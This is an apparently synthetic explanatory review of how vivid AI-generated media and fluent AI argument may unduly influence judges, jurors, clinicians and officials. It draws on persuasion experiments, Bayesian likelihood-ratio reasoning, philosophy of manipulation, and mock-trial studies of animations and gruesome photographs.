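# How emotionally persuasive AI presentations affect judges, jurors, clinicians and officials

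## The question and the argument behind it

In 2025 an Arizona judge sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas to ten and a half years in prison for manslaughter for shooting Christopher Pelkey. Before sentencing, the judge watched an AI-generated video in which Pelkey appeared to forgive Horcasitas, in words written by Pelkey's sister. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), a state appeals court vacated the sentence in September 2026 because the judge had relied on the video, which the court found unreliable.

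The general question is whether vivid AI-generated media and fluent AI arguments sway people who make high-stakes decisions more than the information presented justifies. A message's content is what it states, and its presentation is everything else about it, including pictures, voice, pacing and confidence of tone. Presentation often helps people understand, as when a diagram shows a jury where a bone broke. *Undue influence* here means the part of a change in judgment that the information presented does not justify. (The legal doctrine of the same name, which concerns wills and contracts, is separate.) Courts worried about this problem long before AI, and Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

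### Who the decision makers are

High-stakes decision makers are people whose role gives them the power to decide serious matters for others, such as judges, jurors, clinicians, legislators, regulators and the staff of public agencies. They usually work under some mix of constraints: training, a duty to give reasons, accountability for mistakes, arguments from opposing parties, and later review by someone else. Voters and consumers also make consequential choices, but they aren't trained to make them and don't have to explain them to anyone.

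No role has all of these in full, though a trial judge comes closest. A juror typically has no legal training and gives no reasons for the verdict, but hears lawyers for each side challenge the other's evidence first. A doctor has years of training and answers to a licensing body, but in most consultations nobody argues for a different diagnosis. A legislator hears from rival lobbies and faces the voters, but can vote on a technical bill without understanding it or explaining the vote.

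The constraints also protect in different ways, and some protect less than they appear to. An opponent can supply the fact that an emotional video leaves out. Review comes later and can correct an influence only if there is evidence of it. If a judge was influenced by a video but wrote an orderly opinion that never mentions it, an appeals court has nothing to correct.

### Vivid media and fluent advocacy

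AI gives people who want to persuade two different things, and the first is vivid media. *Vividness* is how concrete, sensory and emotionally engaging a presentation is, as distinct from what it states. Current AI systems can produce realistic images, voices and video from a written description or a few samples.

An *avatar* is a computer-generated figure that speaks a script. It need not resemble a real person. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* describes one such avatar, an AI lawyer that a litigant tried to use in court until a judge stopped it. A *synthetic likeness* is an avatar that has a real person's face and voice and says things that person did not say. A *deepfake* is fabricated or altered media that somebody passes off as a genuine recording. A deepfake could mislead a court about what happened. A synthetic likeness need not deceive anybody if its maker discloses that AI produced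 it, but the court might still give it too much weight.

The other thing is *fluent advocacy*, which is well-formed, confident, fast argument for one side. It comes from *language models*, programs that learn to predict how a passage continues from very large amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Within seconds, a language model can draft a closing speech, argue for a treatment or answer an official's objections one by one.

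An experimenter can hold the facts fixed and vary only whether people read them or watch them on video. The effect of fluent advocacy is harder to separate from the effect of content, because a fluent advocate usually also says more.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI presentations is an argument, and it is easier to test when its steps stand apart:

1. Presentation can move a judgment while the information stays the same.
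2. AI makes such presentation stronger, cheaper or more convincing.
3. Training and role do not protect decision makers.
4. Disclosure and procedure do not correct the effect.

Therefore AI presentations will shift high-stakes decisions beyond what the evidence warrants.

Premise 1 would be false if people made the same judgments whether they received information in plain or vivid form. A *matched-content comparison* tests this by presenting the same information in both forms, so that any difference in judgment comes from the form. A null result from a small experiment would not be enough to reject the premise, because small experiments can miss real effects. The estimated difference would have to be close to zero, with little uncertainty.

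It is difficult to make an explanation more persuasive without changing its content. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people a language model's predictions, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected more persuasive styles to make people follow the AI more often and get fewer answers right. They knew the correct answers, so they could check whether persuasion made decisions worse, which is almost never possible in a courtroom. But their own analysis of the texts found exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme version, and exaggeration changes what an explanation states as well as its style.

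Premise 2 contains three alternatives, and a critic has to refute all of them. The claim about cost is hard to dispute, given that a bereaved family can now show a court a speaking likeness of a dead man. Whether AI material also moves people more than good human work is an empirical question, and the strong form of the premise would be false if the two were equally moving. If premise 2 were entirely false, the old problem of gifted advocates and glossy exhibits would remain, but AI would not have added to it.

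Premise 3 would fail if material that moves lay people did not move judges, doctors or officials, or moved them much less. Some experts expect this. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, thinks such a video has a more limited impact before a judge than before a jury, WBHM reports. Her expectation is informed and may well be right, but most AI persuasion experiments have studied lay volunteers, so they can neither confirm nor refute it.

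Premise 4 would fail if a label, a warning, cross-examination or an appeal brought decisions back to what they would have been after a plain presentation. The Arizona case gives some support to both sides. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals panel wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error", but the appeal was itself a procedure that undid the sentence. The panel's statement is also a legal ruling, and only experiments can measure whether disclaimers change what people conclude.

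Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on the size and direction of the effects. An effect too small to move anyone between acquittal and conviction changes no verdicts, and if both sides in a dispute present equally effective AI material, the effects may partly cancel.

### How researchers report an effect

In an experiment, an effect is a difference between groups. Researchers randomly assign people either to receive the persuasive material or to join a *control group*, which goes through a similar session without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a later difference probably comes from the material.

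*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which online survey participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, held a text conversation, and rated their agreement again. An AI model tried to persuade some participants, and champion-level competitive debaters tried to persuade others. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 *percentage points* (steps on the 100-step scale) relative to the control group. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, with a 95% *confidence interval* from 3.1 to 6.1.

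The interval shows the uncertainty from sampling. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. This interval lies entirely above zero, which makes chance a poor explanation for the result. An interval from −2 to +9 would be compatible with no effect and also with a large one. The 4.6 points are a difference between average ratings, not the percentage of participants who changed sides. Other studies do use percentage points for shares of people, such as the share of mock jurors who vote to convict.

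Experiments use different scales, so researchers often divide a difference by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 58th percentile. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The convention can mislead where a decision has a threshold, because a small shift can change the outcome of close cases even if it doesn't affect most others, and close cases tend to be the ones that reach trial.

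Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54, so participants did not receive the same information from both. The 4.6 points support premise 2 but leave premise 1 open. The researchers list courtrooms among the face-to-face settings where human persuaders might do better or worse than they did in text.

### Careful weighing and reliance on cues

The standard psychological account of why presentation matters is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), which distinguishes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the *central route*, a person thinks hard about the arguments, compares them with what they already know, and judges them on their merits. On the *peripheral route*, the person relies on a cue that makes agreement seem reasonable without any scrutiny of the arguments,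 such as an expert or attractive speaker, a pleasant feeling, or the sheer number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call the careful thinking "elaboration" and treat the two routes as the ends of a continuum. People weigh arguments more carefully when they have the motivation (the issue affects them, or they are responsible for the answer) and the ability (they know the subject and nothing distracts them). As either one falls, they rely more on cues.

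*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes an early experiment that shows how the account works. In it, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri heard a recording that called for a compulsory final exam in each student's main subject. Half heard that the change might come the next year, so that it would affect them, and half that it might come in ten years. Half heard eight strong arguments and half heard eight weak ones. Students were told that the report behind the recording came from either a commission under a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

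Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments produced more agreement than weak ones by roughly 1.1 standard deviations (averaging the published group scores), while the prestige of the source made a difference of only about 0.1. Among students the exam would not affect, the source made a difference of about 0.7 and argument quality about 0.3. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements, again in undergraduates. Celebrity endorsers mattered more to those with little stake in the product.

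Length is the cue most relevant to language models. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite an experiment in which people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. But a longer case may also be a better one, which makes such results ambiguous. Petty and colleagues criticised an earlier study for this ambiguity, because its messages contained either two or six arguments and listeners could have noticed the difference without any thought. They therefore kept the number at eight in their own study. Research on AI has the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more fact-checkable claims persuaded people more, but they say they cannot tell from their data whether each claim added something, whether more claims raised the odds of including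 one that suited the listener, or whether the number itself served as a cue.

On its face, the two-route account counts against premise 3. Judges and doctors carry personal responsibility and know their subjects, and both conditions favour careful weighing of arguments. A duty to give reasons should also encourage this, since, as Petty and colleagues point out, an opinion that rests on examined arguments is easier to defend under challenge.

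There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Motivation does not make up for missing ability, so a conscientious juror who cannot follow the DNA evidence may have little to go on except how expert the witness seems. Careful weighing can also go wrong. Petty and Cacioppo say that it does not guarantee a correct answer, and their model allows for biased elaboration, in which something skews a person's thoughts while they are thinking hard. A judge moved by a video might work diligently through the file and find more that fits the impression it left. The 1981 experiment could not have detected this kind of error, because its "strong" arguments were those that had drawn favourable thoughts in a pretest. It shows that involved students followed arguments that people find convincing, not that those arguments were good. Many later studies reused the same materials, as *A Normative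 And Empirical Approach* (2002) notes, so they share this limitation.

Critics have also questioned whether people who attend more to arguments must attend less to cues. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, prefers a model from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which mental capacity grows with the demands on it. If that model is more accurate, a person with a great deal at stake could take in both the arguments and the cues, so a judge could read every page of the evidence and still be influenced by the video.

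## What it means to be moved beyond the evidence

A judge who has read the whole file may still be right to give a video some weight. Anyone who calls the video's influence undue needs a standard for how much it should have changed the judge's view, and probability theory provides one for questions of fact.

### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule describes how a rational person revises a belief on learning something new. Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*, used its odds form to describe the law's ideal juror:

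odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. It measures *probative value*, which is how much the evidence should change the probability of a fact that matters to the case. In one of Lempert's examples, the criminal left type A blood, the defendant has type A blood, and so do half of the other possible suspects. The match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a probability of one half if he is not, so the ratio is 2.

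Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not help decide the point at issue. Lempert imagines a conservative town where one voter in ten supports the liberal candidate and liberals are no more likely than anyone else to commit the crime. Learning that the defendant is a liberal might anger the jurors, but it should not change their estimate of his guilt.

Suppose a juror thinks it equally likely that a driver did or did not run a red light. A witness testifies that he did. Witnesses like this one would say so in 60% of cases where the driver ran the light and in 20% of cases where he didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The testimony warrants raising the odds from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the juror instead sees an animation of the same testimony and ends at 85%, or odds of about 5.7 to 1, the juror has acted as if the ratio were about 5.7. Dividing 5.7 by 3 gives an excess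 factor of about 1.9.

For a judgment of fact, *undue influence* is the difference between the judgment a person reached after the presentation and the judgment the information warranted. The excess factor measures its size. A factor of 1 means there was no undue influence, and a factor below 1 means the person gave the evidence too little weight.

The same factor shifts a juror's belief more when the evidence is evenly balanced than when it is already strong. An excess of 1.9 raises a warranted 50% to about 65%, but a warranted 95% only to about 97%. Lempert similarly argues that a jury that treats a ratio of 2 as 20 may well reach the wrong verdict, while one that treats 100 as 1,000 will usually reach the same verdict anyway. The factors for independent exhibits multiply, so three exhibits, each overweighted by a factor of 1.9, would together take a juror from a warranted 50% to about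 87%.

Presentation can also change a verdict without changing anyone's view of what happened. Lempert models this with the regret a juror would feel over each kind of mistake. A juror who thinks it ten times worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the juror comes to see the defendant as evil and thinks a wrongful conviction only five times worse, the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83%. A juror who is 87% sure of guilt would then convict instead of acquitting. This shift is also undue, because the law sets the same standard of proof for every defendant. Researchers would not detect it if they asked jurors only for a probability of guilt.

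No real juror is told that the ratio is 3. Lempert accepts that courts often can't specify a ratio, and he offers the model as an aid to thinking about the rules of evidence, not as a calculation for juries to perform. The model still shows that anyone who alleges undue influence is also making a claim about what the evidence was worth.

### Why a difference between two versions is not enough

Suppose an experimenter gives the same testimony to some mock jurors in writing and to others as an animation. The readers' probability estimates average 75% and the viewers' average 85%. If the testimony warranted 75%, the extra ten points are undue. If it warranted 85%, the viewers judged it correctly and the readers gave it too little weight, with an excess factor of about 0.5. If it warranted 80%, the readers were too low and the viewers too high. The two averages are the same in all three cases,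 so the experimenter can't tell from them which case is true.

If the content really is the same, the gap between the groups shows that at least one of them has gone wrong. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". These are the same risk, so patients whose choice depends on the wording are responding to something besides the risk. The percentages alone don't show which wording misleads them.

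People sometimes underuse dry information. Bandes and Salerno (2015), in *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice*, discuss *State v. Collins*, a Tennessee prosecution of a nineteen-year-old student who had given birth in her bathroom. The question was whether she had knowingly drowned a full-term baby, and the trial judge had to decide whether jurors should see photographs of the body. He had heard testimony about the baby's weight, but he admitted the photographs, explaining, "I don't have any concept what seven pounds and six ounces is". An appeals court reversed because the pictures added nothing to the medical testimony on any disputed issue and were plainly prejudicial.

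The judge's remark is a very clear admission that he had not grasped what a number meant. But it doesn't follow that the photographs improved his judgment of what the student knew. They may have given him a better idea of the baby's size and also horrified him more than the question warranted, and the two effects would have appeared as a single change of mind.

The content also may not match after all. A witness can say a car was going "fast", but an animator has to pick a speed. Bandes and Salerno point out that even photographs reflect choices about vantage point, close-ups and what to leave outside the frame. Viewers tend to overlook these choices because a photograph looks like the thing itself.

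When researchers know the correct answer, as in the experiment on persuasive AI explanations, they can better tell whether people were moved beyond the evidence. One wrong answer proves little, since good evidence sometimes supports the wrong conclusion. But over many cases, people who are 85% sure should be right about 85% of the time. If they are right only 75% of the time, they have given something too much weight.

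Another approach is to show people a presentation that contradicts the physical evidence, such as an animation that shows a body landing somewhere other than where police found it. Viewers whose judgments shift towards the animated version have moved in the wrong direction, however much weight the plain version deserved. This is strong evidence that an inaccurate animation can mislead, but it doesn't establish that people give too much weight to accurate ones, which are presumably what most honest lawyers would show.

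### Whether emotion can be evidence

Much of the worry about vivid media is based on the assumption that a decision maker with strong feelings has already erred. That view has a long history in law. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that the ideal judge is "divested of all fear, anger, hatred, love, and compassion". *What Roles Do Emotions Play in the Law?* (Bandes, 2016) quotes a modern scholar, Fiss, who called emotions "inconsistent with the very norms that govern and legitimate the judicial power".

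The Roman philosopher Seneca gave the best argument for this side. He accepted that anger depends on reasoning, since an angry person has judged that somebody did wrong, but he thought that anger then overwhelms that reasoning. Modern psychology partly supports him. Bandes and Salerno report that anger goes with shallow thinking, greater certainty and a search for evidence that justifies the anger. But they also report that sadness goes with careful thinking and uncertainty, so the argument doesn't apply to emotion in general.

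The legal scholar Terry Maroney and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum defend the opposing view that emotions contain judgments about the world. Fear includes the judgment that danger is near, and guilt includes the judgment that one has done wrong. These judgments can be true or false, so an emotion, like a belief, can be accurate or mistaken. In Vanderbilt University's *Anger Management* (2013), Maroney calls anger "the quintessentially judicial emotion" because it involves assessing a wrong, blaming someone for it and assigning punishment, which is what society asks judges to do.

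Defenders of emotion often cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who studied people whose brain injuries had damaged their emotions but spared their other mental faculties. These patients made decisions that harmed themselves or others, or couldn't decide at all. This is good evidence against the ideal of a judge with no feelings, but much weaker evidence that stronger feelings would make a judge decide better, since Damasio's patients had less emotion than ordinary judges.

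In *Judicial Emotion as Vice or Virtue, Perspectives both Ancient and New*, Maroney (2020) proposes that a judge's anger is justified if it rests on accurate premises, is relevant to the judge's task and reflects worthy values. One judge's anger rested on an inaccurate premise when he harshly penalised a lawyer for a statement he believed was false but that turned out to be true. Anger at a litigant over his lawyer's behaviour isn't relevant to the judge's task. Resenting lawyers for successfully appealing a ruling reflects unworthy values, because they had every right to appeal.

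The hardest disagreements are about values. Nussbaum argues that being disgusted by a person means treating them as less than human, so disgust is no basis for law. The legal scholar Dan Kahan replies that disgust can express a proper judgment of the evils people do to each other. Maroney concedes that recognising the judgment in an emotion doesn't settle such disputes.

The likelihood ratio helps with the narrower question of whether an emotional reaction is evidence for a particular claim. A juror looking at photographs of a murdered child would feel the same horror whoever the killer was, so the horror has a ratio of 1 as evidence of who did it. It may still be an accurate response to how terrible the crime was. Salerno and Bottoms point out in The Jury Expert that evidence about harm is supposed to increase punishment, so a harsher sentence doesn't by itself show bias.

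How much emotion should count depends on the decision. Guilt depends mostly on what happened and who did it. Emotion may help jurors pay attention and remember, but it does little to answer those questions. Exceptions arise when the law itself requires a moral assessment, such as whether a murder was especially cruel.

A sentencing court has to assess harm and blame, and it learns about the harm partly from a relative's grief. But some families speak better than others, and how well they speak is a poor measure of how much they lost. Anger can also make a judge less open to facts in the defendant's favour, so an emotion that is relevant to one part of the sentencing decision may distort the rest.

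Nobody's feelings affect whether a tumour is malignant. A doctor who recently missed a malignant tumour may read the next patient's scan differently, but the earlier mistake is not evidence about that scan. A patient's feelings can, however, be relevant to the choice of treatment. If she dreads losing her voice more than she dreads a slightly shorter life, that is a good reason to prefer an operation more likely to preserve her voice.

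A legislator considering a drug's side effects needs to know how bad they are and how often they occur. A film about one injured patient can convey their severity but contains almost no information about their frequency. The legislator may have learned something if she leaves believing that the injury is worse than she had assumed, but if she leaves believing that it is common, the film has moved her beyond the evidence.

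### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Undue influence is an effect on an audience, whereas persuasion, manipulation and deception are acts, which philosophers distinguish mainly by method. *Rational persuasion* gives people reasons they can examine. *Deception* induces a false belief. *Manipulation* is harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that stops short of coercion.

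Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This fits the survival-rate example well, since few patients notice how the wording affects them. But it fits guilt trips and nagging badly, because most people would call these manipulative even though their targets usually know what is going on.

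Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues instead that to manipulate people is to try to make them fall short of three ideals: their beliefs should be true, their attention should go to what matters for the choice, and their emotions should suit the situation. Iago does all of this to Othello, with lies, misplaced suspicion and groundless jealousy. Critics object that peer pressure can manipulate people without tricking them. In 2025 Noggle replied with a broader "Mistake Account", on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. He counts giving in to pressure against one's better judgment as a mistake, but it is still an open question whether pressure works that way.

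These definitions lead to different conclusions about AI media that is openly acknowledged as such. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, distinguish *acknowledged AI evidence*, which everyone agrees came from an AI system, from material that one side presents as authentic and the other calls a deepfake. Knowingly passing off a deepfake as real is deception on any account, but a labelled synthetic likeness could still influence a judge in a hidden way. The judge knows that AI made the video and that the family hopes to move the court, but may not notice how much the face and voice add to the words. On Noggle's 1996 account, whether the judge's pity suits the facts matters more than the label.

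Philosophers also disagree about the role of intention in manipulation. Noggle's 1996 account requires that the manipulator regard the induced belief or feeling as faulty. Jason Hanna thinks it is enough that the belief or feeling is in fact faulty. Michael Klenk focuses on negligence, where someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals good reasons. A grieving sister who sincerely believes every word of her script manipulates nobody by Noggle's 1996 standard, but her video could still influence a judge unduly. A manipulator can also fail, leaving the judge with the view the evidence warranted. Because undue influence doesn't require intention, researchers can look for it in the effects of a language model's text without first deciding whether the model intends anything.

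### Hard cases

Suppose jurors watch a genuine security recording of a murder. The killer wears a mask, the defendant says he was elsewhere, and nothing in the footage helps to identify anyone. The recording's likelihood ratio on the question of identity is about 1, so any increase in the jurors' confidence that the defendant did it is undue, even though nobody has deceived them. After a conviction, the same recording could properly affect the sentence, because it shows how cruel the killing was. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking are easier to defend. The encyclopedia entry describes them as not obviously manipulative even when they contain no new information, and on Noggle's view this would be because the fear is appropriate to the danger.

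A juror who believes a DNA match that a laboratory technician invented and reported in flat technical prose will be badly wrong. But if the juror gave the report the weight that laboratory reports generally deserve, there was no undue influence, because undue influence is measured against the information presented, not against the truth. Some of the most damaging AI fabrications may be of this kind. A forged bank statement can mislead without any emotional power, and the remedy is to check where it came from.

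The hardest case is an accurate argument that someone chooses because it will frighten people. A consultant who wants a contract to repair a dam truthfully tells officials that a collapse would kill 4,000 people, but doesn't mention that engineers put the chance of a collapse at one in a million per year. By Noggle's 1996 standard, this is manipulation if the consultant means to fix the officials' attention on the deaths and make them more afraid than the risk deserves. By the same standard, the consultant is not wrong to choose the argument for its emotional force if he gives both figures and the officials' fear is in proportion to the risk.

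Whether the officials have been unduly influenced depends on what they take the evidence to be. Lempert discusses a similar problem with guilty pleas that defendants later withdraw. He expects jurors to compare how often guilty and innocent people plead guilty, and to treat the plea as very strong evidence because innocent people so rarely do. They should instead compare how often each group pleads guilty and then withdraws the plea. Both rates are lower, but Lempert expects the rate for guilty people to fall by much more, which brings the ratio closer to 1 and weakens the evidence. The officials likewise have a fact about the dam that an interested party selected from many others, and they should give it less weight than if an independent engineer had volunteered it. They can do that only if they know that somebody selected it, and they will do it better if they also ask for the figure that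 the consultant left out.

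## Vividness: pictures, animation and video against the same facts in words

Experiments have given only limited support to the common expectation that a vivid message persuades better than a plain one. After reviewing the laboratory evidence in 1982, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson called the vividness effect "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, reported that vividness often made no difference to attitudes and could make a message either more or less persuasive.

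People may confuse how persuasive a message seems with how much it persuades. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes experiments from 1988 by Taylor, Thompson and others in which participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more. If this is generally true, a judge who finds a video powerful will tend to overestimate its effect on a jury. But the evidence is thin, because the figures Blondé and Girandola give for this work cover only 33 students, far too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

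### The pooled experiments

In a meta-analysis, Blondé and Girandola averaged the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain version of a message. The vivid version might have a photograph, concrete wording, sound effects or a personal story. Vividness shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43) and stated intentions, such as to stop smoking, by 0.39 (0.23 to 0.56).

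These averages are probably too high. Without the most extreme results, they fall to 0.17 and 0.22. One of the largest effects, 2.22 standard deviations, came from comparing statistics with a personal story that contained different information. Blondé and Girandola also had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the underlying numbers, which are the experiments most likely to have found little. Their plots were lopsided in the way that *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, would produce, although they judged such bias unlikely because their test for it fell just short of statistical significance.

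The effects also vary widely around the average. About three quarters of the variation in the attitude results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The published figures imply that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly fall between about −0.4 and +1.0. In an experiment by Frey and Eagly, a concrete recorded editorial won less agreement than an abstract one, by 0.46 standard deviations. They thought the vivid details had distracted the students from the argument.

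That suggests the hypothesis that vividness helps when it illustrates the central point and distracts when it doesn't. In a poisoning trial, an animation of how the poison stops the heart would help the prosecution if the cause of death were in dispute. If the only dispute were over who poured the drink, the same animation might distract from the evidence on that question. The hypothesis is plausible, but Blondé and Girandola found no support for it when they sorted 31 experiments by whether the vivid material matched the argument. The difference in effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.39. That interval is too wide to refute the hypothesis, since it includes differences larger than the average effect of vividness.

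Kisielius and Sternthal's explanation is that vividness makes people think more about a message, which makes it more persuasive only if the extra thoughts are favourable. Blondé and Girandola found larger effects on attitudes in experiments whose participants had more favourable thoughts. But only six experiments had measured those thoughts, and people who are already persuaded will report favourable thoughts anyway.

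They also found that vividness had an effect on attitudes 0.41 standard deviations larger for positive topics, such as an attractive product, than for negative ones, such as a disease. Trials are mostly about negative topics, so the overall average may overstate the effect of vividness in court. However, many of the positive messages were advertisements, and people may simply be easier to sway about products they care little about. About four fifths of the experiments used students, and none of the participants was deciding anything serious for someone else.

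### Video against a transcript

The cleanest comparison of video and text with matched content comes from politics. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested short videos in two survey experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans. One experiment used 48 professionally made political advertisements, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcripts reproduced every spoken word and described the important images, so both versions contained nearly the same information.

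The researchers asked participants separately whether the event had really happened, for instance whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public colleges should be free, and whether they agreed with the message itself. Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, but raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. The large samples make these estimates precise enough that an average advantage above 0.16 on agreement is very unlikely. Across individual clips, video's largest advantage on agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage on belief.

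Video's advantage of about 0.1 standard deviations is small, but reading the transcript shifted agreement by only 0.07 and 0.14 compared with receiving nothing, so video roughly doubled the persuasive effect of the words. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that as much as half of a video's influence comes from something other than its information. They also think they may have overstated video's advantage, because a good article might have persuaded more people than a transcript did.

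For a trial, the result on belief matters more than the result on attitudes, because verdicts often depend on whether something happened. It is harder to say whether the extra belief was undue. A recording of Sanders is better evidence of what he said than a typed transcript, which anyone could make up. Some of the extra belief may therefore have been justified, at least in 2021. Generative AI weakens this justification, because a fabricated speech on video is now cheap to produce. The justification never applied to reconstructions that both sides acknowledge to be reconstructions, since these don't record anything. (How people respond to a deepfake they know to be fake is a separate question.)

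Pictures may affect belief by making a claim easier to think about. According to The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013), a photograph helps people imagine a claim and recall related ideas, and people tend to believe what comes to mind easily. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest the same may be true of video. If so, a picture could make a claim more believable without frightening or saddening anyone, and a judge who screens exhibits only for emotional content would miss the effect.

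### Animations in mock trials

Courtroom experiments usually use *mock jurors*, volunteers who read or watch a shortened trial and then give a verdict. In 1997 Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn asked mock jurors whether a person who died at the foot of a building had fallen or jumped. According to The Psychologist, the body lay either 5 to 10 feet from the edge, which fits a fall, or 20 to 25 feet away, which fits a jump, and a computer animation either matched or contradicted that distance. An animation that matched the physical evidence helped jurors reach the conclusion it supported, and one that contradicted the evidence made them more likely to reach the wrong one.

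The animation drew participants towards the wrong conclusion, which was clearly undue influence. Norris (2014) adds, in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, that the participants poorly understood how falling objects behave. They apparently took their physics from the animation, whether or not it was correct. Jurors who understood physics better, or who heard an opposing expert explain it, might have noticed the contradiction.

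Rempel and Burke (2023), in *Technology on trial*, found something similar in a very different case. They had 238 undergraduates read the transcript of a fictitious murder trial and hear the defendant's testimony, either by itself, with still images, or with an animation of his account. The odds of acquittal were about five times as high with the animation. At that ratio, if 30% of jurors would acquit without the animation, about 69% would acquit with it. The animation helped the defendant whether other testimony supported or contradicted his account.

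Once the jury has heard a defendant's testimony, an animation of his account should add almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio close to 1) unless it includes something that can be checked. The animation could still be defended on the grounds that jurors who only heard the testimony failed to follow it and so gave it too little weight. This defence is reasonable when the rest of the evidence fits the defendant's account, but much weaker when the rest of the evidence contradicts it. The size of the animation's effect is less certain than its existence, because there were only about 80 students for each form of testimony.

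Other experiments have had less clear results. In 2006 Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson found that animation helped in one type of case but not in another. According to Norris, they think researchers know little about why animations influence decisions or when that influence becomes a problem.

One likely problem is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. A jury in a negligence case must decide what a driver should have foreseen, but already knows there was a crash. According to the University of Illinois, psychologists who tested 117 undergraduates found that an animated reconstruction could double this bias compared with text and diagrams. Even an accurate animation could have this effect, because every vehicle in it is already moving towards the collision.

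*The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence* reports no significant difference in verdicts among 91 mock jurors who saw photographs, 3D-printed models or digital 3D models. Each group had between 24 and 34 members, so the experiment could reliably have detected only differences of about 35 percentage points or more. It also had no group that received the facts in words alone.

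Norris reviews experiments in which an animation's colours or angle of view changed people's judgments. He also cites an experiment in which an animation shown alongside expert testimony helped people remember the evidence two weeks later, which would be a benefit in a long trial. He warns that mock jurors' verdicts have no consequences, while in a real trial the other side can cross-examine, the judge instructs the jury, and the animation is one exhibit among many. These differences could weaken an animation's effect, though the experiments don't show by how much.

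No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have shown mock jurors generative AI video or an AI-made reconstruction of a disputed event. The animations in the studies above are the nearest substitute. AI video fills in faces, weather and movement that no witness described. It also looks much more realistic than the animations of 1997, so it might have a larger effect. But jurors may be more suspicious of video now that they know how easily AI can fabricate it.

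### Gruesome photographs

Research on photographs of victims' injuries bears more directly on the worry about emotion. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) gave people a summary of a murder trial with either more or less detail about the wounds. Some also saw photographs of the wounds, some saw neutral photographs of the crime scene, and some saw no pictures. Wisconsin Law Journal's *The Grim Power of Grim Evidence* (2007) reports a conviction rate of 8.8% among those who saw no pictures and 38.2% in a comparison group that saw photographs.

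The size of that apparently enormous effect is uncertain, because the experiment had just over 100 participants, and 8.8% of a third of them is about three people. If the comparison group was the same size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to nearly 50 percentage points. The neutral photographs also raised the conviction rate, but gruesome descriptions in words did not. If an ordinary picture of the scene has a similar effect, horror can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps any photograph makes the prosecution's account easier to imagine.

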